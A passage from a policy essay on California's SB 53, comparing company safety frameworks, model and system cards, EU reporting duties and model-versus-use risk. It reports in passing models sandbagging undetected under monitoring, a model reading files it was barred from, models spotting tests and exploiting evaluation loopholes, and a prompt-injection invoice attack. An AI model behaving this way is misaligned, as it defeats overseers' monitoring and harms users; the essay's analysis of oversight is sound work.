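SB 53 could not preserve the implied pause because legislators had never copied it into the law. They let each company decide what to promise, so when a company changes its promises, its legal obligations change too.

Other parts of the template have remained in use after the practice behind them changed. Anthropic now regards fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels as "overly rigid" and prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that a model is safe. The EU code still requires signatories to define tiers in advance and outline the safeguards for each, much as Anthropic did in 2023. Statutory definitions can last in the same way. Anthropic declines to use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in the RSP, but it recommended that definition to other lawmakers in a June 2026 proposal for legislation (Anthropic, 2026).

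Legislators could have written the pause into law, as early drafts of SB 1047 came close to doing. That would have required a threshold that stayed meaningful, which is difficult to write. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research in February, April and July of 2026. The EU code avoids this difficulty by naming the risks and letting companies set the thresholds. That was enough to get OpenAI to cover manipulation in its documents again, but only in a paragraph, and the European Commission will probably have to insist if it wants more.

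## From model cards to the statutory transparency report

A safety framework describes a company's general approach to risk, while SB 53's transparency report covers a single model. The legislature took the report's format from the system card. AI companies had developed the system card from the model card, a short document that researchers designed for much simpler systems.

### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model publish one or two pages about it. Electronics makers already supplied data sheets showing how a component performs under different conditions, but buyers of AI models had nothing similar, so faults came to light only after companies had put models into use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect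 her face.

The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are conditions that might affect how well the model works, such as who is in a photo, which camera took it, and the lighting.

The section on intended use also lists uses the developer advises against, an idea that came from warning labels on food and toys. One of the two example cards is for a model that detects smiles. The card recommends the model for fun applications, such as adding cartoon smiles to photos, but not for detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling.

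Mitchell and colleagues most emphasize breaking down results by group and by combinations of groups. Their smile detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other people. The table uses made-up figures to show how an average can hide such errors.

| Group | Photos labelled "smiling" | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Older women | 200 | 10 | 5% |
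| Younger men | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Older men | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |

The overall error rate of 5.5% looks acceptable. Splitting the results by gender alone gives about 7% for men, and splitting them by age alone gives 8% for older people. The 14% rate appears only when the table combines gender and age.

### The system card

In March 2023, OpenAI issued a system card with GPT-4. People could use GPT-4 for almost anything, unlike a single-purpose model such as a smile detector, so a list of intended uses couldn't describe it well. OpenAI instead described the harms it had looked for, which ranged from false statements and biased content to help with weapons and cyberattacks. It also showed how its safeguards had changed the model's answers between an early version and the launched one. The word "system" reflects how safety also depends on what surrounds a model,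 such as filters and rules for users.

According to *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of test results, the original model card has a section on ethics but no dedicated structure for safety tests and risk assessments.

Companies then gave dangerous capabilities more space in their model cards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 31.5 pages in OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models, about 16 of them on severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens by stating that the model is the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It then describes the resulting safeguards, including encryption of the model's weights and alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it. The card also reports some unflattering findings, including that the model, when instructed to evade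 monitoring in tests, could deliberately do badly without the monitors noticing.

Companies use different names for these documents. The essay *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* groups OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards with Google DeepMind's "model cards" for Gemini and a technical report from Cohere.

### SB 53's transparency report, field by field

Every frontier developer must publish seven basic items, according to the enacted text on Public.Law:

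1. The developer's website.
2. A way for people to contact the developer.
3. The model's release date.
4. The languages it supports.
5. The kinds of output it supports, such as text or images.
6. Its intended uses.
7. Any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Large developers must add summaries of four further things:

1. The assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their frontier AI framework.
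2. The results of those assessments.
3. The extent to which outside evaluators took part.
4. Other steps they took to follow the framework for this model.

A smaller developer's report could fit on half a page and leave out risk. A large developer's report must discuss risk, but a summary is enough, and the act doesn't require the developer to describe its test methods or publish its test questions.

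A developer must publish the report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. So a model that only the developer's own staff use needs no public report.

The law accepts a system card or model card as the transparency report only if the card contains every required item. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the same interpretation.

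The next clause encourages, but expressly does not require, developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". So the legislature knew that the best companies might publish more than the act required.

### The European documents

The EU asks developers for more information than California does, but makes less of it public. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that developers disclose to regulators under the AI Act, while SB 53 has them publish on their own websites. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers use the Model Documentation Form to describe a model's technical details and the Model Report to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

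| | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Documentation Form | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | General-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones | Models with systemic risk |
| Contents | Seven basic items, plus risk summaries from large developers | Design, size, distribution, training process, data, computation and energy use | Reasons for judging the risk acceptable, test results, safeguards and outside evaluators' reports |
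| Readers | The public | The EU's AI Office and national authorities on request; companies that build on the model get a part of it | The AI Office |
| What stays confidential | Passages the developer redacts, for example to protect trade secrets or security | Everything, unless the developer chooses to publish it | The full report; developers publish a summary only where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires it |

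Confidentiality allows the EU to ask for details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. The Model Report, for instance, must include samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the relevant tests, so that officials can judge the results themselves. In California, anyone can read and criticise the published report, but neither the public nor the state automatically receives the evidence behind it.

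### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long. The two names refer to the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The table compares the card's contents with SB 53's requirements.

| Part of the card | Pages | Does SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, including output, usage rules, contact and outside testing | 11–13 | Mostly |
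| Biological and chemical risk, automated AI research, alignment risk | 14–44 | In summary |
| Cyberattacks | 45–58 | In summary |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | 59–76 | No |
| Misuse of AI agents and attacks on them | 77–89 | Mostly not |
| Alignment tests, including honesty and evading safeguards | 90–138 | In summary, where they bear on catastrophic risk |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | No |
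| Capability benchmarks | 166–205 | No |

About 85 pages, or 40% of the card, cover subjects that SB 53 doesn't mention. The required content could also be much shorter. Anthropic's four-page executive summary already gives the main risk findings and mentions outside testing by METR, so that summary and the three-page introduction might have come close to meeting SB 53's requirements.

The card includes far more about risk than the law requires, but little about some of the basic items. In the introduction, Anthropic calls the model "multilingual" and warns that quality varies by language, but does not list the languages. It covers uses mainly by linking to its Usage Policy, which sets out what users may not do. No heading in the table of contents mentions radiological or nuclear weapons, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and Anthropic's compliance framework both include them.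 This does not necessarily violate the act, because it requires summaries only of assessments carried out under the framework.

The card also covers manipulation, probably because the EU code includes it as a category and SB 53 does not. Anthropic tested whether a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and that version scored within the range for the second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

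Some of the most useful passages are probably voluntary. For example, an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and said it was reporting it "for transparency".

Few people will read 210 pages for every model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card that followed in November, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that after so many cards he concentrates on what is new. Anthropic also publishes short summary tables for its models, with fields for the release date, types of input and output, training data and main test results. These are closer in form to the original model card, but the field for acceptable uses again only links to the Usage Policy.

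### How much companies disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computation), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

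Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) assessed one leading model from each of 13 companies. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires data because its Claude 4 system card listed the main sources, such as public web pages, paid contractors and users who had opted in. The point was for making the disclosure, which the researchers could not check because they had no access to the training data.

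The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The latest drop exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies, including xAI. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

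The researchers scored the companies before SB 53 took effect, so the results can't measure the law's impact, but they do show what information was missing when it passed. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. They usually published some risk evaluations, though often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of risk evaluations, but its transparency report has no field that matches any of the 34 indicators on data, computation and other resources. The law therefore mostly requires information that leading companies were already fairly willing to give.

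### Did the law secure the practice?

The act's deadline is the strongest support for Anthropic's argument that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly dropping practices such as system cards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google said in 2025 that it would publish a detailed technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models only once they were generally available, and meanwhile it called a model a "preview" even though people could already use it. Under SB 53, that label probably wouldn't delay the report on a covered model, because the duty to publish depends on whether third parties can use the model.

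The law could also increase disclosure most at the companies that disclose least. xAI tied for the lowest score in the index, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, the xAI model the researchers assessed, exceeds California's compute threshold. A company like xAI can no longer release a frontier model without publishing a report.

The criticism that SB 53 set its minimum too low is largely correct for leading companies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and its specifications for how the models should behave, neither of which SB 53 requires. Even Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would have required system cards to summarise "evaluation procedures", which SB 53 doesn't expressly mention.

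A low minimum does little harm if leading companies keep exceeding it, but they appear to have cut some voluntary content. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, reviews a card issued after the law took effect. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, and that cards from OpenAI and Google had similar limits on transparency. Anthropic's September 2026 card also doesn't list opted-in user data among its training data, as the company had for Claude 4, though the training data itself may have changed. SB 53 doesn't require any of these details, so it couldn't prevent the cuts.

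The ban on misleading statements might encourage companies to publish less. In comments on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the act, one reader argued that companies would be safest saying nothing about catastrophic risk. Another replied that the act requires them to publish risk summaries and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The first reader answered that the incentive would remain wherever the law doesn't require disclosure, such as in interviews and blog posts. The same argument applies to the voluntary parts of a system card. So far the effect looks small, since both Anthropic and OpenAI published long cards in September 2026 that included embarrassing findings.

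OpenAI's card also includes a dated log of changes, a useful practice that SB 53 doesn't expressly require. In one entry, OpenAI corrected results on a health benchmark after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. The act requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but its section on transparency reports doesn't mention correcting an old one.

### What the 2019 model card had

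Mitchell and colleagues presented their design for model cards at a conference in January 2019. They wanted the cards to serve software developers, organisations choosing a model and people a model might harm. Someone harmed by a model could use its card to understand what had happened and seek a remedy. The report SB 53 requires gives such a person a contact address but little other help unless the harm is catastrophic.

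Under the 2019 design, a model card would describe the test data and the reasons for choosing it, the training data where possible, the uncertainty in each result, and any groups the tests had missed. SB 53 requires none of these. It keeps the statement of intended uses and adds restrictions on use, but a restriction on using a model for medical diagnosis doesn't show how often its diagnoses are wrong.

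Mitchell and colleagues doubted that model cards could soon be standardised well enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested combining them with outside audits. SB 53's ban on false statements addresses part of this problem, but legislators removed the bill's audit requirement.

The largest omission from the statutory report is results by group. Some companies still publish them voluntarily, and Anthropic's September card includes tests of social bias and performance in different languages. On languages, SB 53 requires developers only to name those a model supports. A developer could therefore list Swahili without disclosing that its model refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Swahili than in English.

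## Risk located in the model, and risk that arises in use

SB 53's compute threshold, risk assessments and transparency reports all concern models. But people mostly use models inside products, and two products built on the same model can pose very different risks. Critics of frontier AI policy argue that much of the danger depends on how and where people use a model, so testing a model by itself can't establish that it is safe.

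### Model, system, deployment and setting

A model is a trained program, made up mainly of its weights. A system combines a model with other software, such as a chat window, filters that block dangerous answers, or tools for sending email. Deployment means making a model or system available for use. The setting is everything around the system, including who uses it, for what purpose, and what people or rules are in place to catch its mistakes.

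Researchers disagree about what an AI system includes. The first International AI Safety Report, a research survey written by 96 experts, defined a system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued that the definition should also include users and organisations, because unsafe behaviour often emerges from the interaction between people and software.

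SB 53 does not clearly separate a model from a system. In AGORA's copy of the text, the act defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. A lawyer could argue that this definition includes the model's filters and tools. But the act identifies a frontier model by the computation used to train it, and training changes the weights, so it seems more natural to read "model" as the weights alone. The act puts no duties on a hospital or bank that uses the model.

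### The argument from misuse

The best-known version of the critics' argument is an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). It deals mainly with misuse and has four steps:

1. Whether an output causes harm usually depends on facts outside it, such as who receives it and why.
2. The model often lacks those facts, and a malicious user can withhold them.
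3. The model therefore can't refuse harmful uses without also refusing many harmless ones.
4. So most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

Their main example is phishing, where a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid helping only by refusing to write ordinary emails. Scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work better because they check the link itself, whoever wrote the message.

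Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the first step has exceptions. One is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They gave non-consensual intimate images as another but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. They added that a developer might still reasonably refuse all requests for nudes, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify.

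Given that correction, the third step involves a tradeoff, because a developer has to decide how many harmless requests to refuse in order to stop a harmful one. On biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping. But a safeguard that falls short of certainty could still be worth having if it stops most attackers and inconveniences some biologists.

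The second step is strongest when the model has access to only one request. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a company that runs its own model can review hundreds of requests from one account and suspend the user. This defence is outside the model but under the developer's control, so a law that regulates developers can require it. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on the model's refusals than to regulating the companies that make models.

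They also wanted outsiders to lead tests of whether a model is useful for hacking, because they saw an incentive for developers not to find out. A developer that finds its model is useful for hacking and has no way to prevent that use must either withhold the model or admit that it is knowingly releasing an offensive tool. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they approach outside assessment.

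One of the essay's recommendations did become part of California's approach. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policymakers to assess marginal risk, and Newsom's expert group later recommended the same. But the essay's version also takes into account existing defences, such as email scanners, while SB 53's exclusion for public information is based only on what people could already find out.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

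Accidents need a separate argument because no one intends them. System safety is an engineering discipline that developed in the 20th century as technology became more complex. Its practitioners first define the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and then look across the design, the staff and the management for conditions that could lead to those losses.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many accidents happen even though every component works as specified. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) In one example, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8 airliner. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

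Dobbe argues that a reliable component doesn't guarantee safety and isn't always necessary for it. Accurate face recognition can help a government persecute people more efficiently. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since developers can't set safety requirements for a model without knowing the context in which people will use it.

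This conclusion goes too far, because a test can show that a model has an ability that would be dangerous in almost any hands, even though no test can show that it is safe in every setting. Kroll and colleagues more moderately call tests of models necessary but insufficient. They are less moderate about hypothetical future AI, and reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. That position now looks hard to defend, because two months after they published, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks, so at least one severe risk no longer depends on a future invention.

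### One model in three settings

Suppose a hypothetical model underestimates the urgency of 2% of medical emergencies. Used as a chatbot, it might tell someone with chest pain to wait until morning. The person might believe it, ask a relative or call an ambulance anyway, and the developer would probably never learn which.

A hospital then uses the same model for triage, deciding which patients doctors should see first. If 50 emergencies arrive each day, the model underestimates the urgency of one. If nurses reviewed every case and caught nine in ten of these mistakes, about 37 a year would get through. If the hospital came to trust the model and had nurses review only half the cases, about 200 would. The number of uncaught mistakes would rise more than fivefold without any change to the model.

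A company connects the model to its email and bank account so that it can pay invoices. A criminal sends an invoice containing hidden instructions to pay a different account, an attack called prompt injection. If the company requires approval for payments over $1,000, each successful attack costs it at most $1,000. With no limit, one attack could empty the account. A chatbot without access to the account might only give its user a strange summary of the same invoice.

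The developer could train the model to ignore hidden instructions, which would help every customer. But only the company can set its payment limit, and only the hospital can decide how many cases nurses review. Under SB 53, the developer would publish one transparency report for the model, and neither customer would have to publish anything.

Kroll and colleagues describe a real failure of this kind in an older and simpler type of AI. A US healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs and could misdirect care even when it predicted costs well. Its developers had worried about bias but overlooked the effect of using cost to measure illness.

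### Why regulate models at all

Cullen O'Keefe, now of the Institute for Law & AI, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in a May 2024 post, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse and testing them for weaknesses were not useless, so the two sides disagree mainly about emphasis.

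There are good practical reasons for a law to start with models. Very few companies make the most capable ones, and the European Commission describes the Code of Practice's safety chapter as relevant to only a limited number of providers. It is much easier for a regulator to get to know ten developers than the thousands of businesses that build on their models. Developers also have a model before anyone else does, so they can retrain it or hold it back.

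A company's filters and account bans don't protect anyone from a model's dangerous capabilities if a thief copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere, or if the developer publishes them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that open and closed releases might not differ much in safety if most defences are outside the model. That is plausible for phishing, where the recipient's email scanner works in either case, but less so for a weapon against which there is no comparable defence.

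Evidence on biological weapons has also strengthened the case for regulating models. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the relevant information was already online and that the hard part was the physical work, such as obtaining materials and growing cells. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

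Users can't check for this kind of danger themselves. A hospital can compare a triage model's answers with its past cases, but it has neither the expertise nor any reason to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Even specialists outside the company often lack the necessary details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

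It therefore makes sense for developers to test for dangers that are much the same everywhere, and for customers to test for those that depend on local conditions. SB 53 covers part of the developer's testing, but another law would have to cover the hospital's. The hospital would also need information from the developer, and SB 53's short list of intended uses provides very little of it.

### What California's legislators knew and what they covered

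California's legislators knew about the wider range of risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took three categories of risk from the first International AI Safety Report. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include false answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks come from many people relying on the same few models, and include job losses and several hospitals or banks failing because of one shared flaw.

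The committee noted that some of these risks had already caused harm, including deepfakes, bias, unreliable answers, privacy violations and lost jobs. It described loss of control and widespread social harm by malicious actors as less established. SB 53 nevertheless deals mostly with severe events that had not yet happened. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the act's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

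| Risk the committee described | Does SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk cover it? |
|---|---|
| Help with a biological or chemical weapon | Yes, if a single incident could be severe enough |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, if severe enough and without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes, if a single incident could be severe enough |
| Bias and false answers | No |
| One flaw that disrupts many hospitals or banks | Generally no, unless the model also does something the act lists |
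| Job losses and market concentration | No |

The committee defended the act's list of dangerous conduct by saying that each item had required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. Companies use the same kind of test for their capability thresholds, identifying risks by what a model can do. Such a test can't identify the danger in the triage example, which arises because the model isn't good enough and the hospital trusts it too much. A more capable model might even reduce that danger.

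So an inherited blind spot only partly explains the act's omission. The legislature used a company concept that is poorly suited to bias and unreliable answers, but its own analysts had described those problems a few pages earlier. The legislature seems to have knowingly chosen a narrow law. The committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", and opponents had pressed for further cuts.

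### $2 billion in separate frauds

SB 53's requirement of a "single incident" excludes some very large harms. If criminals used a frontier model to defraud 200,000 people of $10,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, twice the act's threshold for property loss, but the frauds would count only if they arose from a single incident.

In one version, thousands of unconnected criminals use the model to write convincing messages. These frauds are clearly separate incidents. Because humans direct them, they also probably fail the act's condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight.

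In another version, a single AI agent finds the victims, deceives them and collects the money without supervision. This is theft by false pretence, which the act lists. The attorney general could argue that one agent following one plan caused one incident. The developer could reply that there were 200,000 thefts on different days, and that legislators removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft. The act doesn't define "incident", so a court would have to decide.

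By contrast, if an unsupervised agent stole $1.1 billion from one bank in an afternoon, the loss would meet the act's definition of a catastrophe, even though the larger loss might not.

This affects what developers have to do. If a risk isn't catastrophic under the act, a developer doesn't have to assess it in its framework or summarise it in a transparency report. Nor does it usually have to report the harm afterwards. Apart from catastrophic harm, the incidents that developers must report are:

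- access to, changes to or theft of model weights without permission, if this causes death or injury;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer outside a test, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A developer would probably not have to report an agent that escaped control and took $300 million without hurting anyone, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in that way.

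Deaths can be spread out in the same way. If 100 hospitals used the triage model and each lost one patient a year because of it, the total would be twice the act's threshold of 50. But these would be 100 separate incidents, and ranking a patient too low isn't on the list of conduct anyway.

There is still a reasonable case for the single-incident rule. Without it, almost any product that millions of people use could eventually count as a catastrophic risk, because it could contribute to 50 deaths over time, as cars and medicines do. A developer can also plan for an attack on a bank in a way that it can't for 200,000 frauds by strangers, many of which might have happened without AI. The rule works well for deciding which dangers need emergency planning, but it is a poor guide to which harms are largest.

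The EU's definition is better at capturing harm that builds up, because the risk doesn't have to come from a single incident. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be able to spread widely and must have a significant impact on the European market, because of a model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health and safety. But the risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, so fraud that a criminal could commit just as easily with an older model might not qualify, even if it totaled $2 billion.

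### Laws on particular uses

Other laws may cover harms that SB 53 omits. Fraud is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses, and a hospital that harms a patient through negligence may be liable whether or not software was involved. If governments regulated the sectors that use AI, as Howell suggests, they would be building on laws like these.

The EU separates rules for models from rules for uses more explicitly. Alongside its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and imposes lighter transparency duties on others, as Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the triage system comes under the high-risk rules and the model inside it under the general-purpose rules.

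Dividing responsibility can still leave gaps between companies. In the invoice example, the weakness is in the model but the bank account belongs to the customer. The developer can say the customer should have set a payment limit, and the customer can say it expected the model to ignore hidden instructions. Dobbe warns against leaving such problems to ordinary users, arguing that once developers know how a model can fail in use, the failure is foreseeable, and the companies that develop or deploy the system should be responsible for preventing it.

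### Rules on internal use

SB 53 does directly regulate one setting, the developer's own company. Staff there might use a new model to write code, run experiments or monitor other models, sometimes with access to computers that customers cannot reach. Newsom's expert group warned that capable systems might learn to deceive people and evade controls. It added that other high-risk technologies commonly have rules on internal deployment.

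A large developer must therefore cover internal use in its framework, including how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". Only officials who need the information may see the confidential summaries the developer sends to the Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports must also state whether the incident involved internal use.

These duties concern only catastrophic risk, so they wouldn't cover an internal agent that deleted a year of research. The act also doesn't define "extensively", so a developer can decide for itself whether a trial with 50 employees counts. The developer can also propose a different reasonable schedule for its summaries instead of the usual three months.

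The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines "use" to include the developer's own use, so its rule against proceeding while risks are unacceptable also applies inside the company. Companies that sign the code must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used the model, and how they expect to use it, to develop, oversee and evaluate other models.

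Outside audits could show whether companies' internal controls work in practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors look at a whole company, including its internal deployments, security and decision-making. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws conclusions about the whole organisation. The audits they recommend would be broader than the ones Illinois will require.

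### How far the rules now look beyond the model

The EU's Code applies to models, not AI systems, according to its introduction. But the same passage tells developers to consider the software into which others may integrate a model and the computing power available when the model runs. Considering computing power at that stage partly makes up for the limits of the compute threshold, which counts only the computing power used in training.

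The Code's list of possible risk sources includes access to tools, the number of users, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. A signatory that sells its own AI products must monitor the model inside them. It must also explain to the AI Office its assumptions about how others will use and integrate the model. For the invoice agent, a developer might have to disclose that it had assumed a person would approve large payments, if this mattered to a systemic risk. An official could then ask whether customers do have a person approve them.

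This brings the setting into the assessment, but mostly through the developer's predictions, and the developer may know little about, for example, staffing in a particular hospital. The Code suggests collecting user feedback and holding frequent discussions with affected people, but only as examples of monitoring methods, so a signatory can choose others.

OpenAI has also moved towards assessing systems. Its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, recommends that developers adapt risk assessments to a model's "deployment context". It also recommends that federal agencies ban AI systems from government computers until those systems have undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Under the proposal, evaluators would test the systems "as deployed", with their safeguards, "rather than the underlying model in isolation".

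That wording concerns only government computers, and it is narrower than what system safety researchers want. OpenAI refers to safeguards and controls, while Dobbe would also include staff, training and work procedures. The approach also suits OpenAI commercially, because a company that runs its own models can get credit for its filters and monitoring, while a developer that publishes its weights cannot control which safeguards others keep. Still, testing a system as people will use it gives better evidence about that use than testing the model alone.

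### How much harm arises in use

Most of the harm documented so far involves people using models in particular settings. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, and that there is growing evidence of criminals and government-linked groups using it in real cyberattacks. They describe the criminal use of AI-generated content as well documented, but say systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. No reliable figure yet exists for the share of harm that a better model would have prevented.

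Even a good count wouldn't settle where the law should intervene. A fraud may happen on a victim's phone, but the cheapest way to prevent it could be monitoring by the developer, checks by the bank or a change to the model. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence against laws meant to prevent rare events.

Firmer evidence supports the view that tests before release can't be the only check. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Monitoring models in use is therefore more valuable, even for the risks SB 53 covers.

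California's yearly summaries of critical safety incidents will provide some evidence from 2027, but they won't fill the gap in the data. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to review their reports. Because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, a summary could show no incidents in a year when criminals used frontier models in thousands of frauds.

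## Why developers' terms prevailed over those of safety engineering

Engineers had standards and methods for managing dangerous technology long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. SB 53 mentions standards, but it relies on the companies' concept of a capability threshold to identify dangerous models. The EU's Code of Practice uses terms from both safety engineering and the companies' frameworks.

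### What the older methods require

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a general procedure for managing any kind of risk. A developer following it would set a limit on how much risk to accept, look for what could go wrong, estimate each risk, compare it with the limit and reduce it if necessary. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with such standards. The standards describe how to search for risks, whereas the companies mostly start from a fixed list of dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

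ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for organisations that make or use AI. A developer following it assigns responsibilities, assesses its systems' risks and their effects on people, and chooses from 38 listed controls. It can then have an outside body certify the result. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to law, contracts or context. A certificate therefore shows that a company manages risk in an orderly way, but not that its models are safe.

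The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under it, an organisation records why it is building a system, whom the system will affect and what matters in the setting where people will use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that this is harder for frontier models because they have many uses.

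Functional safety concerns equipment that has to work to prevent an accident, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists the main functional safety standard, IEC 61508, among the sources for assessing AI. At the standard's strictest level, the target for equipment in continuous use is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur at most once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying.

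Nancy Leveson of MIT developed a different method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps: define the losses to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, find control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why they might happen. In an example from *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a spacecraft's computer switches off the landing thrusters in mid-air because it registers the vibration of the unfolding legs as touchdown.

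A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, warns that a safety case gives little assurance unless someone has searched systematically for hazards, because it may otherwise omit an important one.

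### One danger, analysed twice

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The model could help defenders repair their programs and attackers break into them.

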